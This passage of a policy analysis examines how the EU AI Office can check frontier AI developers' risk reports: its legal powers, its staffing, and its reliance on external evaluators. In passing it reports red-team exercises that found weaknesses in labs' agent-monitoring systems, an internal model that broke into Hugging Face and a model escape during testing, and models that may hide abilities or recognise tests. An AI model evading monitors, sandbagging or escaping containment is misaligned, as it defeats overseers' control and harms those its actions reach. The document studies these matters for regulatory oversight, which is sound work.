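A reviewer of a company's report starts with the questions the company chose to address. METR has also tried setting the questions itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. An assessor who asks all four companies about the same danger can notice if one of them has ignored it.

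Reviewers can also test what a developer writes about a safeguard by attacking it. Anthropic's risk reports rely partly on internal monitoring of agents. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of the company's monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found several new weaknesses. Someone who had only read a description of the monitors would have had little chance of finding these weaknesses.

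No government institute appears to have published a comparable review of a developer's whole risk argument. Institutes such as AISI mostly test models themselves. The closest case is probably AISI's investigation of Claude Mythos 5 after the July incident, which it published alongside Anthropic's analysis. Unlike METR, which often depended on the developer for basic facts, AISI had run the tests itself, so it already had the transcripts and knew the test conditions. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. But the investigation covered one kind of behaviour, and Anthropic's argument about the model's overall risk has many other parts.

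### Do written arguments help the reviewer?

These examples bear on an older dispute about safety cases. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), recommend that AI developers write them. The structure helps a reviewer see which points to challenge. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, had warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. An official British inquiry into a military aircraft that exploded in 2006, killing 14 people, found that those who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the plane was "safe anyway".

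The review of Opus 4.6 is a good example of what supporters hope for. Anthropic had described eight ways sabotage might lead to a catastrophe. METR judged the alignment tests to be weaker than Anthropic believed, and could work out that this undermined the case on three of the eight and left the other five mostly intact.

Critics can point to the survey, whose title, wording and one-sided follow-up all favoured the answer the company expected. The sentence reporting the result mentioned none of these problems. The 2025 report also contained some padding, which can make an argument look stronger than it is. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model was too unreliable for complex sabotage. METR replied that this was barely evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick.

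Anthropic's written argument helped METR decide which documents to ask for, but it could not replace them. Because Anthropic stated that its conclusion rested mainly on the survey, METR knew to examine the survey most closely, but only the questionnaire and the follow-up records revealed what was wrong. Supporters of written arguments could fairly say that Anthropic would have been just as biased without one. Such arguments can be less helpful than they should be, though, and METR complained that the 2025 report did not make clear which pieces of evidence were critical to the conclusion.

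Another approach is to have someone argue the opposite case. Leveson proposed that engineers try to show that a system is unsafe. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Anthropic has so far added reviews, which only partly achieve this. An internal team reviewed its sabotage reports, and the August 2026 report contains a review by Claude. But a reviewer of a finished argument still starts from the topics it covers, whereas writing the opposite case requires looking for topics it leaves out.

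Reading the developer's case first might also bias a reviewer towards its conclusion. METR accepted the main conclusion about risk in both of its sabotage reviews and in both reviews on automated research. Anthropic may have been right each time. The absence of a catastrophe since then doesn't show that it was, because a catastrophe would also have been unlikely if the true risk was, for example, 2% rather than "very low". METR called an argument inadequate while agreeing with its conclusion, which is some evidence against a strong bias.

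An experiment could help settle the dispute, but none appears to exist for AI risk reports. The closest studies, which Anthropic cited in 2025, tested audits of models rather than reports. Researchers planted a hidden flaw in a model, and auditors found it. METR was not surprised, because the flawed behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, and it doubted that the result would carry over to subtler flaws.

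A similar study of documents would be fairly cheap. Researchers could plant a few errors in a set of results, such as miscounted refusals, a broken task and a missing scenario. They could give half the reviewers only the results and the other half the results plus a persuasive argument that the model is safe. The argument might well help reviewers notice the missing scenario but make them less likely to recount the refusals.

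## What can the AI Office demand beyond the report?

METR could see only what developers agreed to show it. The AI Office has the legal power to demand documents, answers and access to the model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The table lists the steps in the order the Office would normally take them, using claims from the cyber example.

| Step | Legal condition | What it could settle in the cyber example |
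|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | None | Details missing from the report, such as the number of refusals |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance | Whether the provider reported all its cyber tests and counted the 24 successes correctly |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information obtained is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk | Whether better tools would lift the success rate above 20% |
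| Required measures (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; some measures have a further condition | Nothing about the test, but the Commission can overrule the provider's view that a 20% limit is safe |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules or ignored a demand, intentionally or negligently | Nothing directly, but false answers become expensive |

### Talking first

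The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The Office may use its formal powers if these are not enough. The Act also mentions a "structured dialogue", which the Office may choose to hold before it requests information, access or measures.

The AI Office can probably fill accidental gaps just by talking to the provider. For example, a provider that forgot to state how many runs ended in refusals has little reason to hide the number.

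It's less clear whether a provider risks a fine for misleading the Office in such a conversation. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the law, allows the Commission to fine a provider that failed to comply with an Article 91 request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". That wording might cover anything a provider tells the Office, or only its replies to formal requests. Article 91 mentions the fine only in connection with requests, which favours the narrower reading. The same doubt applies to a false statement in a Model Report, although that could also be evidence of a breach of Article 55. The Office therefore has a good reason to put its most important questions in a formal request, even if it has already heard the answers.

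### Requests for information

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request the documents that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its work. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors in their answers.

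"Any additional information" covers much more than the Code requires in a Model Report. In the cyber example, the Office could ask for:

- a list of every cyber test the provider ran on the model, including those it abandoned or considered irrelevant;
- the score after each round of elicitation, and the hours its testers spent;
- the number of harmful requests its filters stopped last month, and its evidence about how many they missed;
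- any written advice from the testing team against releasing the model.

The Office would still rely on the company for the answers, but a false answer could now lead to a fine. An employee who knows that an answer is false can also contact the Office, which, according to Mätzler, has launched a whistleblower tool.

The Office probably cannot use Article 91 to make a provider run a new experiment, because the article covers only documents and information. If nobody measured how the score changed with more elicitation, the provider can honestly reply that it doesn't know. That reply might be evidence that the provider's testing fell short of the state of the art.

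### Is a "simple request" binding?

Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first requests, sent on 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". This phrase has a specific meaning in EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under both, the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may leave a simple request unanswered, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. It must answer a decision or risk a fine.

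Article 91 of the AI Act describes only one kind of request, to which the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. On this wording, any request the Commission sends under Article 91 is binding, even if it is called a "simple request".

A provider that ignored a request could still argue that the title had misled it. This argument seems weak against the duty to answer, but it might help the provider avoid a fine, since the Commission would have to show intent or negligence. The Commission could easily prevent the argument by stating in each request that an answer is compulsory.

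### Can the Office get the raw evaluation data?

The AI Office can probably demand full test logs if the provider still has them. Article 91 of the AI Act doesn't mention test logs, but Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and the Office can hardly judge a test without seeing how it went. It therefore wouldn't have to rely on the Code's vague rule about a "sufficiently large number" of samples, and it could also request logs from companies that never signed the Code, such as Meta.

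The wording of the request would matter. A provider could plausibly object to a demand for every log from every test, but it would have more trouble objecting if the AI Office asked for the logs of the 176 failed runs of one test because the report doesn't explain why they failed.

A provider can't hand over logs that it has deleted, and Article 91 does not give the Commission an express power to order providers to preserve data. The Office should therefore ask for important logs soon after a model's release.

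Data held by third parties, such as external evaluators, is harder to get because Article 91 requires only the provider to answer the Office. The provider may not have an evaluator's logs, since the Code forbids providers to store them without permission. The Office would then need the evaluator's cooperation. The Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" under suitable agreements, but AISI, which has some of the most relevant data, is not a regulator.

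An evaluator might hesitate to volunteer documents. If the case leads to formal proceedings, the Commission may give the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts access to those documents. The outside experts must keep them confidential, but an evaluator that wants to reuse its secret test tasks still has reason to worry.

### Testing the model itself

The Office needs to run the model to find out what better tools would change. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may evaluate a model after consulting the Board, which consists of member state representatives. It may do this to assess compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. This second purpose doesn't require an earlier request for information, and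 the words "in particular" suggest that the Office doesn't have to wait for an alert.

Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes further. Under it, the Commission can demand "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and can also demand more than that, but the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

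The Implementing Regulation lists several kinds of access without explaining what each is for. These are some likely uses:

| Access | What the AI Office could find out |
|---|---|
| API | Whether the model succeeds more often with better tools or more attempts, and whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks |
| Internal access | What versions without the public safeguards can do |
| Source code | Whether filters and monitoring software work as the report describes |
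| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) | Whether fine-tuning removes refusals or brings out a hidden ability |
| Hosting infrastructure | Which version customers get, and whether its safeguards are switched on |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state while it runs | Whether the model internally recognises a test, and how it behaves when testers suppress that recognition |

API access may be enough to check the claim about elicitation if the provider's testers just used poor tools. If the model hides its ability or refuses to cooperate, the Office would probably need internal access or the weights.

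The Commission can also specify how quickly the provider's systems must respond and how much work they must handle at once. Slow access could ruin an evaluation. If each run takes five hours and the Office can do only one at a time, 200 runs take about six weeks. With 50 runs in parallel, they take 20 hours. The Implementing Regulation forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", but it contains nothing about who pays for the computing power.

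The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could "track or record" the Commission's use of the model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read the logs might work out what the Office suspects, or train its next model on the test tasks. But logs also help people notice when a test goes wrong, as in AISI's July incident, so the Office needs good monitoring of its own if it has the provider's logging switched off.

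The Office would also need records if it based a fine on the evaluation. It would have to give the provider the documents it cited, and the provider would look for errors in them.

For claims about how the filters perform in real use, the Office would still need the provider's own records.

### Rules for independent experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, directly from the scientific panel, or through public procurement.

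When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources; previous appointments by the Commission; and contracts with the provider concerned "or any other provider" over at least the past 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but an external evaluator that recently tested the model for its developer would be an awkward choice, even though it might know the model better than anyone else outside the company.

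Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security. The provider can object to an expert. The Commission may end an appointment if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, if the expert's security is inadequate, or if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence. The high standard of proof for objections should make it difficult for a provider to delay an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another.

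### What a provider can contest

Trade secrets are a weak reason for refusing access, because the Act's confidentiality rule restricts what the Commission can do with a company's secrets but doesn't entitle the company to withhold them. The rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, in the information it obtains. The Commission must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete data it no longer needs.

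A more pessimistic post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies can often obstruct access merely by claiming confidentiality, while regulators have to meet a disproportionately high standard. The criticism of the standard has some basis, because authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and the Act doesn't define that phrase. The criticism about confidentiality seems overstated. Article 78 contains no right to refuse, and in formal proceedings the Commission can make a company justify its confidentiality claims document by document. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

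A provider's stronger objections concern proportionality and security. It might argue that the Office doesn't need the weights if it can answer its question through an API, and that a copy on the Commission's computers would give thieves a second target. The Implementing Regulation requires access to weights but doesn't mention handing over a copy, so the Office could agree to work on the provider's own machines. That would be safer for the weights, but it would be harder for the Office to ensure that nobody was watching its tests.

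Logs of real use also pose a privacy problem because they can contain users' private conversations. Totals or an anonymised sample could often be enough for the Office.

A provider can also ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline. The Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm the investigation. For an older model, the provider could point to the transition period that runs until August 2027. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, recommends that providers document which of their models are currently subject to the rules.

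These objections could delay or narrow a request, but they are unlikely to defeat one that names a specific claim in the Model Report and asks only for what the Office needs to test that claim.

Confidentiality may cause more trouble when the Office compares companies. If it accuses one provider of poor elicitation because a rival got far better results from a similar model, the accused provider is entitled to see the documents cited in the Commission's preliminary findings, with business secrets blacked out. A few of the accused provider's outside lawyers and experts can usually see the whole unredacted file, though in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document. The rival would presumably prefer not to have its test results used this way.

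### Ordering changes to a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the provider's representative in the EU;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk";
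- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The law calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

The list strangely omits the duties in Article 55. If a provider's cyber tests were too weak, the Commission could fine it for breaching that article, but it isn't clear that the Commission could order better tests. A recital reproduced by Springlex, a site that republishes EU law, describes requests for measures as a way to enforce the Act's obligations in general. This supports a broader reading, although recitals explain a law and can't normally add powers that its articles leave out.

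Oddly, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can demand a better filter as a mitigation measure, but the text sets no such condition for withdrawing the model. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate, which would be difficult if a better filter might solve the problem. On 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesperson spoke of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models only "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

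No test can settle whether a success rate below the provider's 20% limit means an acceptable level of harm. Article 93 is the closest the Act comes to a way of settling it. If an evaluation gives the Commission serious and substantiated concern about a model that succeeds 12% of the time, the Commission can demand stronger safeguards even though the model is below the limit. The provider could challenge that judgement in court.

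A provider can try to avoid such an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. It might promise to limit the model's advanced cyber abilities to verified customers. The Commission can make the promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law. Binding commitments might make the model safer quickly, but nobody would learn whether the original 12% was right. The Office could reduce this problem by insisting on seeing the test data before it accepts an offer.

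### Emergency measures

An evaluation may take months, and a signatory can submit its Model Report as late as launch day. The Implementing Regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can include stopping a provider from making a model available on the market.

The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also have a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law. An alarming test result alone may not meet this condition. A breach of the Code alone would not meet it either, because the provider must have infringed the Act itself. A provider that released a highly capable hacking model without any serious cyber testing would be a much clearer case.

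The Commission's power to order interim measures looks vulnerable to a legal challenge, because the AI Act's articles on enforcement against model providers don't mention such measures. The Implementing Regulation relies mainly on two provisions of the Act that let the Commission set detailed rules for evaluations and for fining procedures. A provider could argue that blocking a launch is a new power, not a detail of procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that the Implementing Regulation only clarifies how it may do so in an emergency.

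Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a separate reason for a fine either. To be safe, the Commission could request the same restriction under Article 93, since the Act clearly allows fines for ignoring such a request.

### How large can a fine be?

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to providers with turnover above €500 million.

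Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for breaking the relevant rules, failing to comply with a request for information or a required measure, and failing to give access to a model. Lawfare, however, gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for providers that fail to answer a request for information or deny access to a model. The lower figures seem to come from the Act's general rules on penalties. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains that those rules apply them to false information given to national authorities or to notified bodies, which are organisations that certify products.

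Lawfare estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would be more than €9 billion, so 1% would be more than €3 billion. If the 1% maximum applied, a company with something serious to hide might sometimes pay less by withholding the evidence than by handing it over. Under the actual rule, the fine for refusing to provide evidence can be as large as the fine for the violation it would have revealed.

The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made under the Code, so it can't simply impose the maximum fine for a late reply. It also seems unable to charge a provider for each day of delay, because Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set the amount but never gives the Commission the power to impose them.

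Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission normally has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. The five years start again whenever it takes certain steps, such as requesting information or access to a model, but the total can't exceed ten years, not counting time in court. The Office could therefore return to an old Model Report if new evidence showed that the provider had lied, as long as the Office still had the report and could prove what the provider knew.

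### Does any of this apply to unreleased models?

All these powers concern general-purpose AI models and their providers. The Act's definition of such models excludes those that companies use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. This may put some of the most capable models outside the law. Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and some models never reach the public. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that OpenAI attributed the broadest confirmed role in this summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to an "internal-only research model".

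The case for excluding these models is based on the Act's wording. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so the provider's duties seem to assume a release. The official explanation in Recital 97 also says the obligations should apply "once" a model is on the market. The Act covers AI *systems* that a company puts into service for its own use, but it doesn't use that phrase for models.

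Lawmakers also did not change this wording when they amended the Act in July 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. By contrast, a 2025 California law explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

The main case for including internally deployed models is in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that examines both sides. One argument is that a company can place a model on the market by using it in its own business, because the Act's definition covers supply for "use" in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Pistillo cites the Commission's guidelines, which list using a model in "internal processes" as an example of placing it on the market.

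His quotation leaves out an important condition. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines cover internal processes only if they are essential for providing a product or service to others, or if they affect the rights of people in the EU. An internal model that runs part of a company's customer service would probably count, while one that researchers are only testing probably wouldn't.

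Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. A model needs tools and permissions to do useful work inside a company, and these make it part of an AI system. He reads Recital 97 as treating the model as though it were on the market if the company puts that system into service for its own use in the EU. But the same recital exempts models used for "purely internal" processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The argument also seems weaker for a system that only staff in California use.

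Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers models that a company uses internally, unless the company developed and uses them solely for scientific research. Even if this fairly broad reading is right, research and testing before internal use begins would arguably remain exempt, so a model that escaped during such a test could fall outside the law.

*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. By the Act's definition, these are planned tests outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. An accidental escape in which a model breaks into another company's computers doesn't fit that description well, though one could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it because the model is acting in the real world.

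The Act applies much more clearly to models that a company later releases. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the duties apply throughout a model's life, which for the Commission starts with pre-training. The Office can therefore ask about tests run before release. The Act might even cover some models that a company never releases, because the Commission could argue that an internal research model and a public product from the same pre-training run are versions of one model.

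The Office's powers before a model's release are less certain. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 doesn't state this. The Commission can use interim measures to prevent a model from reaching the market, which suggests that it expects to act before some launches. A provider could already have broken the law by then, for example by failing to notify the Commission that its model had crossed the compute threshold. The Commission's case is weaker if the provider has no plans to release the model.

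Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to this summer's incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but might not require companies to report future ones.

Until a court decides, the Office's safest approach is to tie its questions about unreleased models to released ones. If an internal model escaped from a test environment, and the provider tests its public models in the same environment, the Office needs to know what went wrong in order to judge the public models' safety. The Code also requires a Model Report to describe how the provider uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Office could follow up with a formal request, though a provider might refuse any question that concerned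 only an unreleased model.

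## Does the AI Office have the people to check the reports?

The AI Office can demand the logs of 176 failed test runs, but it needs people to read them. About 40 people work in its AI safety unit, and Model Reports are only part of their job.

### Counting the staff

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for tech sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, and most of those had a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

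That total was no higher than the one the Commission had announced two years earlier. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the AI Office was supposed to have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the number at a little over 125 in September 2025.

Most of these people work on things other than checking Model Reports. The EU portal data.europa.eu lists six units in the AI Office, including ones for robotics, innovation policy and health. Only two, "AI Safety" and "Regulation and compliance", have an obvious role in checking the reports.

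In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave a lower figure of 36 people for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, which is presumably the same AI safety unit. A few people may have left since June, or the two sources may have counted temporary staff differently. In late September, the New York Times put the number at about 40, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. These differences are too small to matter much here.

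The 38 extra people that the Commission presented on 31 July matter more. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described them as a new team that would begin monitoring AI companies. There are two reasons not to add them to the 40 and conclude that nearly 80 people now check Model Reports.

First, some of the 38 new staff had probably not started. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission was still recruiting when enforcement began. Forkast (2026), a less reliable source, mentions a call for about 40 contract agents that closed on 8 September. These may well be the same posts, in which case many of them would be filled in late 2026 or 2027.

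Second, the AI Office has more to supervise than before. It now also enforces rules for AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, as the European Commission explained in July. In November 2025, the Office planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI systems, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Time that staff spend on other duties, such as the labelling of deepfakes, isn't available for reviewing Model Reports.

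### Pay and recruitment

Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the AI Office's job advertisements. EU staff pay little tax, so this is decent pay for an academic. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, and the Commission's rigid pay scales make it hard to compete.

Recruitment faces other obstacles besides pay. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. The AI Office has still attracted good people, including researchers from Oxford and AISI and a Google employee, but at least two of its staff left for AISI in 2025.

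Hiring can be slow. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, about 19 months later, in July 2026. Abate works on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, which fits the job well. He is to support the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, including testing and evaluation, but also innovation and adoption. He can improve the reviewers' methods, but one adviser can't do much of their reading for them.

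### How many would be enough?

The most specific public estimate comes from Pour Demain, a think tank that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare reported in May 2026. Lawfare doesn't give the calculation behind the number, so it is better treated as an informed opinion than as a measured need. It also covers only one part of the AI Office's work. Transformer gave the same number for a different quantity, the total staff it expected the whole Office to have if the hiring planned for late 2025 succeeded.

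Others have arrived at similar numbers. An older opinion piece in European Business Review called for more than 200 staff in two of the Office's units, and pointed out that Virkkunen had promised 200 for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has also asked for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units. In May 2026, he and four colleagues from other parties warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

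These numbers seem to be based more on comparisons with other regulators than on an estimate of the work involved. The comparison is still informative, because the Commission evidently thought supervising large platforms needed about 200 people.

Britain's AISI had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations that Transformer cites. AISI can pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles.

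AISI has no law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on testing and research. The AI Office also has to write guidance, answer companies' questions and prepare cases that would hold up in court. This makes the gap in technical capacity wider than the gap in headcount. But the Office doesn't need to match AISI if its main task is to check other people's tests.

In November 2026, Pour Demain and two other organisations published an open letter calling on the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about, for example, computing use and evaluation results. They did so because the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

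### Sixty experts, mostly part-time

The AI Office can get some expertise from the Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its 60 members, most of them academics, serve renewable two-year terms. They include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter. A list the Commission published also includes Abate, who is therefore both an adviser inside the Office and a member of the panel that advises it.

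The panel's best-known power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a systemic risk. Suppose that panel members learn that free software raises the success rate of the model in the cyber example from 12% to 30%. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the process would go roughly like this:

1. Members draft the alert, with reasons. They can do so on their own initiative.
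2. At least half of the panel plus one, or 31 members, must vote for it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. It can ask for more information, and the alert doesn't count as complete until it has received that.
4. The Office either closes the alert or informs the Board and takes action. If it acts, a rapporteur and two other panel members advise on the measures.

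This could work well for evidence that is already public, but it works less well for Model Reports because the regulation gives the panel no general right to read them. A rapporteur who needs a provider's confidential information must get the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and show that the task is impossible without it. The AI Office can refuse the request. If it agrees and the provider answers, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the material.

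So if those three found a serious flaw in a provider's logs, they would need 28 more votes from colleagues who were not allowed to see the logs. They could still describe their concern in general terms, or persuade the AI Office to act without an alert. But the rule makes the panel a poor second check on confidential reports.

The members also have other jobs. The Commission pays them only when the AI Office has requested the task and they serve as rapporteur or contributor, so they aren't paid for drafting an alert on their own initiative. If each of the 60 gave the panel ten days a year, the total would be 600 days, about as much as three full-time reviewers. The panel is more useful for its range of expertise, because it can probably find someone who understands an unusual biology test, which a unit of 40 often can't.

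The panel has at least been quick to take up relevant topics. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of models, and about models becoming harder to monitor.

### Contractors and the cybersecurity agency

The Commission can also buy help. In 2025 it prepared a €9.08 million tender, split into six lots, for technical assistance in monitoring compliance and assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. If a specialist costs €200,000 a year including overheads, the whole sum pays for about 45 years of work. That would more than double a unit of 40 for one year, or add about 11 people a year if the work were spread over four.

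Spending on test tools could achieve more than spending on reading reports. A contractor might build a set of cyber tasks for the AI Office to run on every new model. The Office could then compare providers directly, without reconciling each company's private tests.

But testers also need access to the models. The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Office has been able to compel access since August, so this should be a smaller problem now.

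Anthropic did offer access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Virkkunen told Parliament that ENISA supports the AI Office's parent department in the Commission and that department's cybersecurity unit. ENISA also has a permanent seat in the Advisory Forum, which brings together companies, academics and civil society. Its specialists could judge whether the tasks in a cyber test resemble real attacks. But the AI safety unit is already strongest in cybersecurity, so the Office needs more help with biology and manipulation, where ENISA's specialists would be less useful.

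### Evaluators whom the providers choose

The largest pool of outside labour may be the external evaluators that signatories have to use. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a signatory must have qualified, independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to doing its own testing.

There are two exceptions. The first, for "similarly safe or safer" models, should rarely apply to a company's most capable new model, because such a model will usually score higher on the relevant benchmarks. The second applies if the signatory searched early, for instance through a public call, and found nobody suitable. The signatory must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

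Companies might need the second exception quite often. Lawfare describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. If eight signatories each needed tests for four risks, a single generation of models would require 32 evaluations. In 2026, the AI Office selected 20 experienced organisations to discuss the subject.

The signatory chooses the evaluator and will often pay it. Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to explain its choice in the Model Report, but the AI Office has no say in the choice beforehand. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its criticism. Even an unpaid evaluator may need the signatory's goodwill to get access. Staufer and colleagues' survey found that evaluation reports disclosed very little about how evaluators were chosen and paid.

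The AI Office has started to work out what qualifications and independence evaluators should have when providers engage them. It asked experts about this in its June 2026 invitation, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Separate legal rules cover experts whom the Commission appoints. At the workshop on 15 July, attended by 19 organisations, the Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence.

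The resulting report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, came out on 21 October. It states that evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants liked the proposal overall but had questions and concerns and suggested clarifications, including on the criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change.

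A score would help the Office decide how much weight to give an evaluator's findings, but it would not show how a particular evaluation went. An excellent organisation given one week and an API with all safeguards switched on may learn less than a mediocre one given two months and full access.

The AI Office is therefore also looking at "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work inside the company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. It plans a workshop on this for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for the workshop, dated 27 November 2026, asks whether such evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, and on what grounds a provider might redact their findings. It also raises the possibility of a regulator grading the evaluators. Evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to share its views, and the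 call mentions rotation and cooling-off periods as possible safeguards.

### Can their reports replace the Office's own checks?

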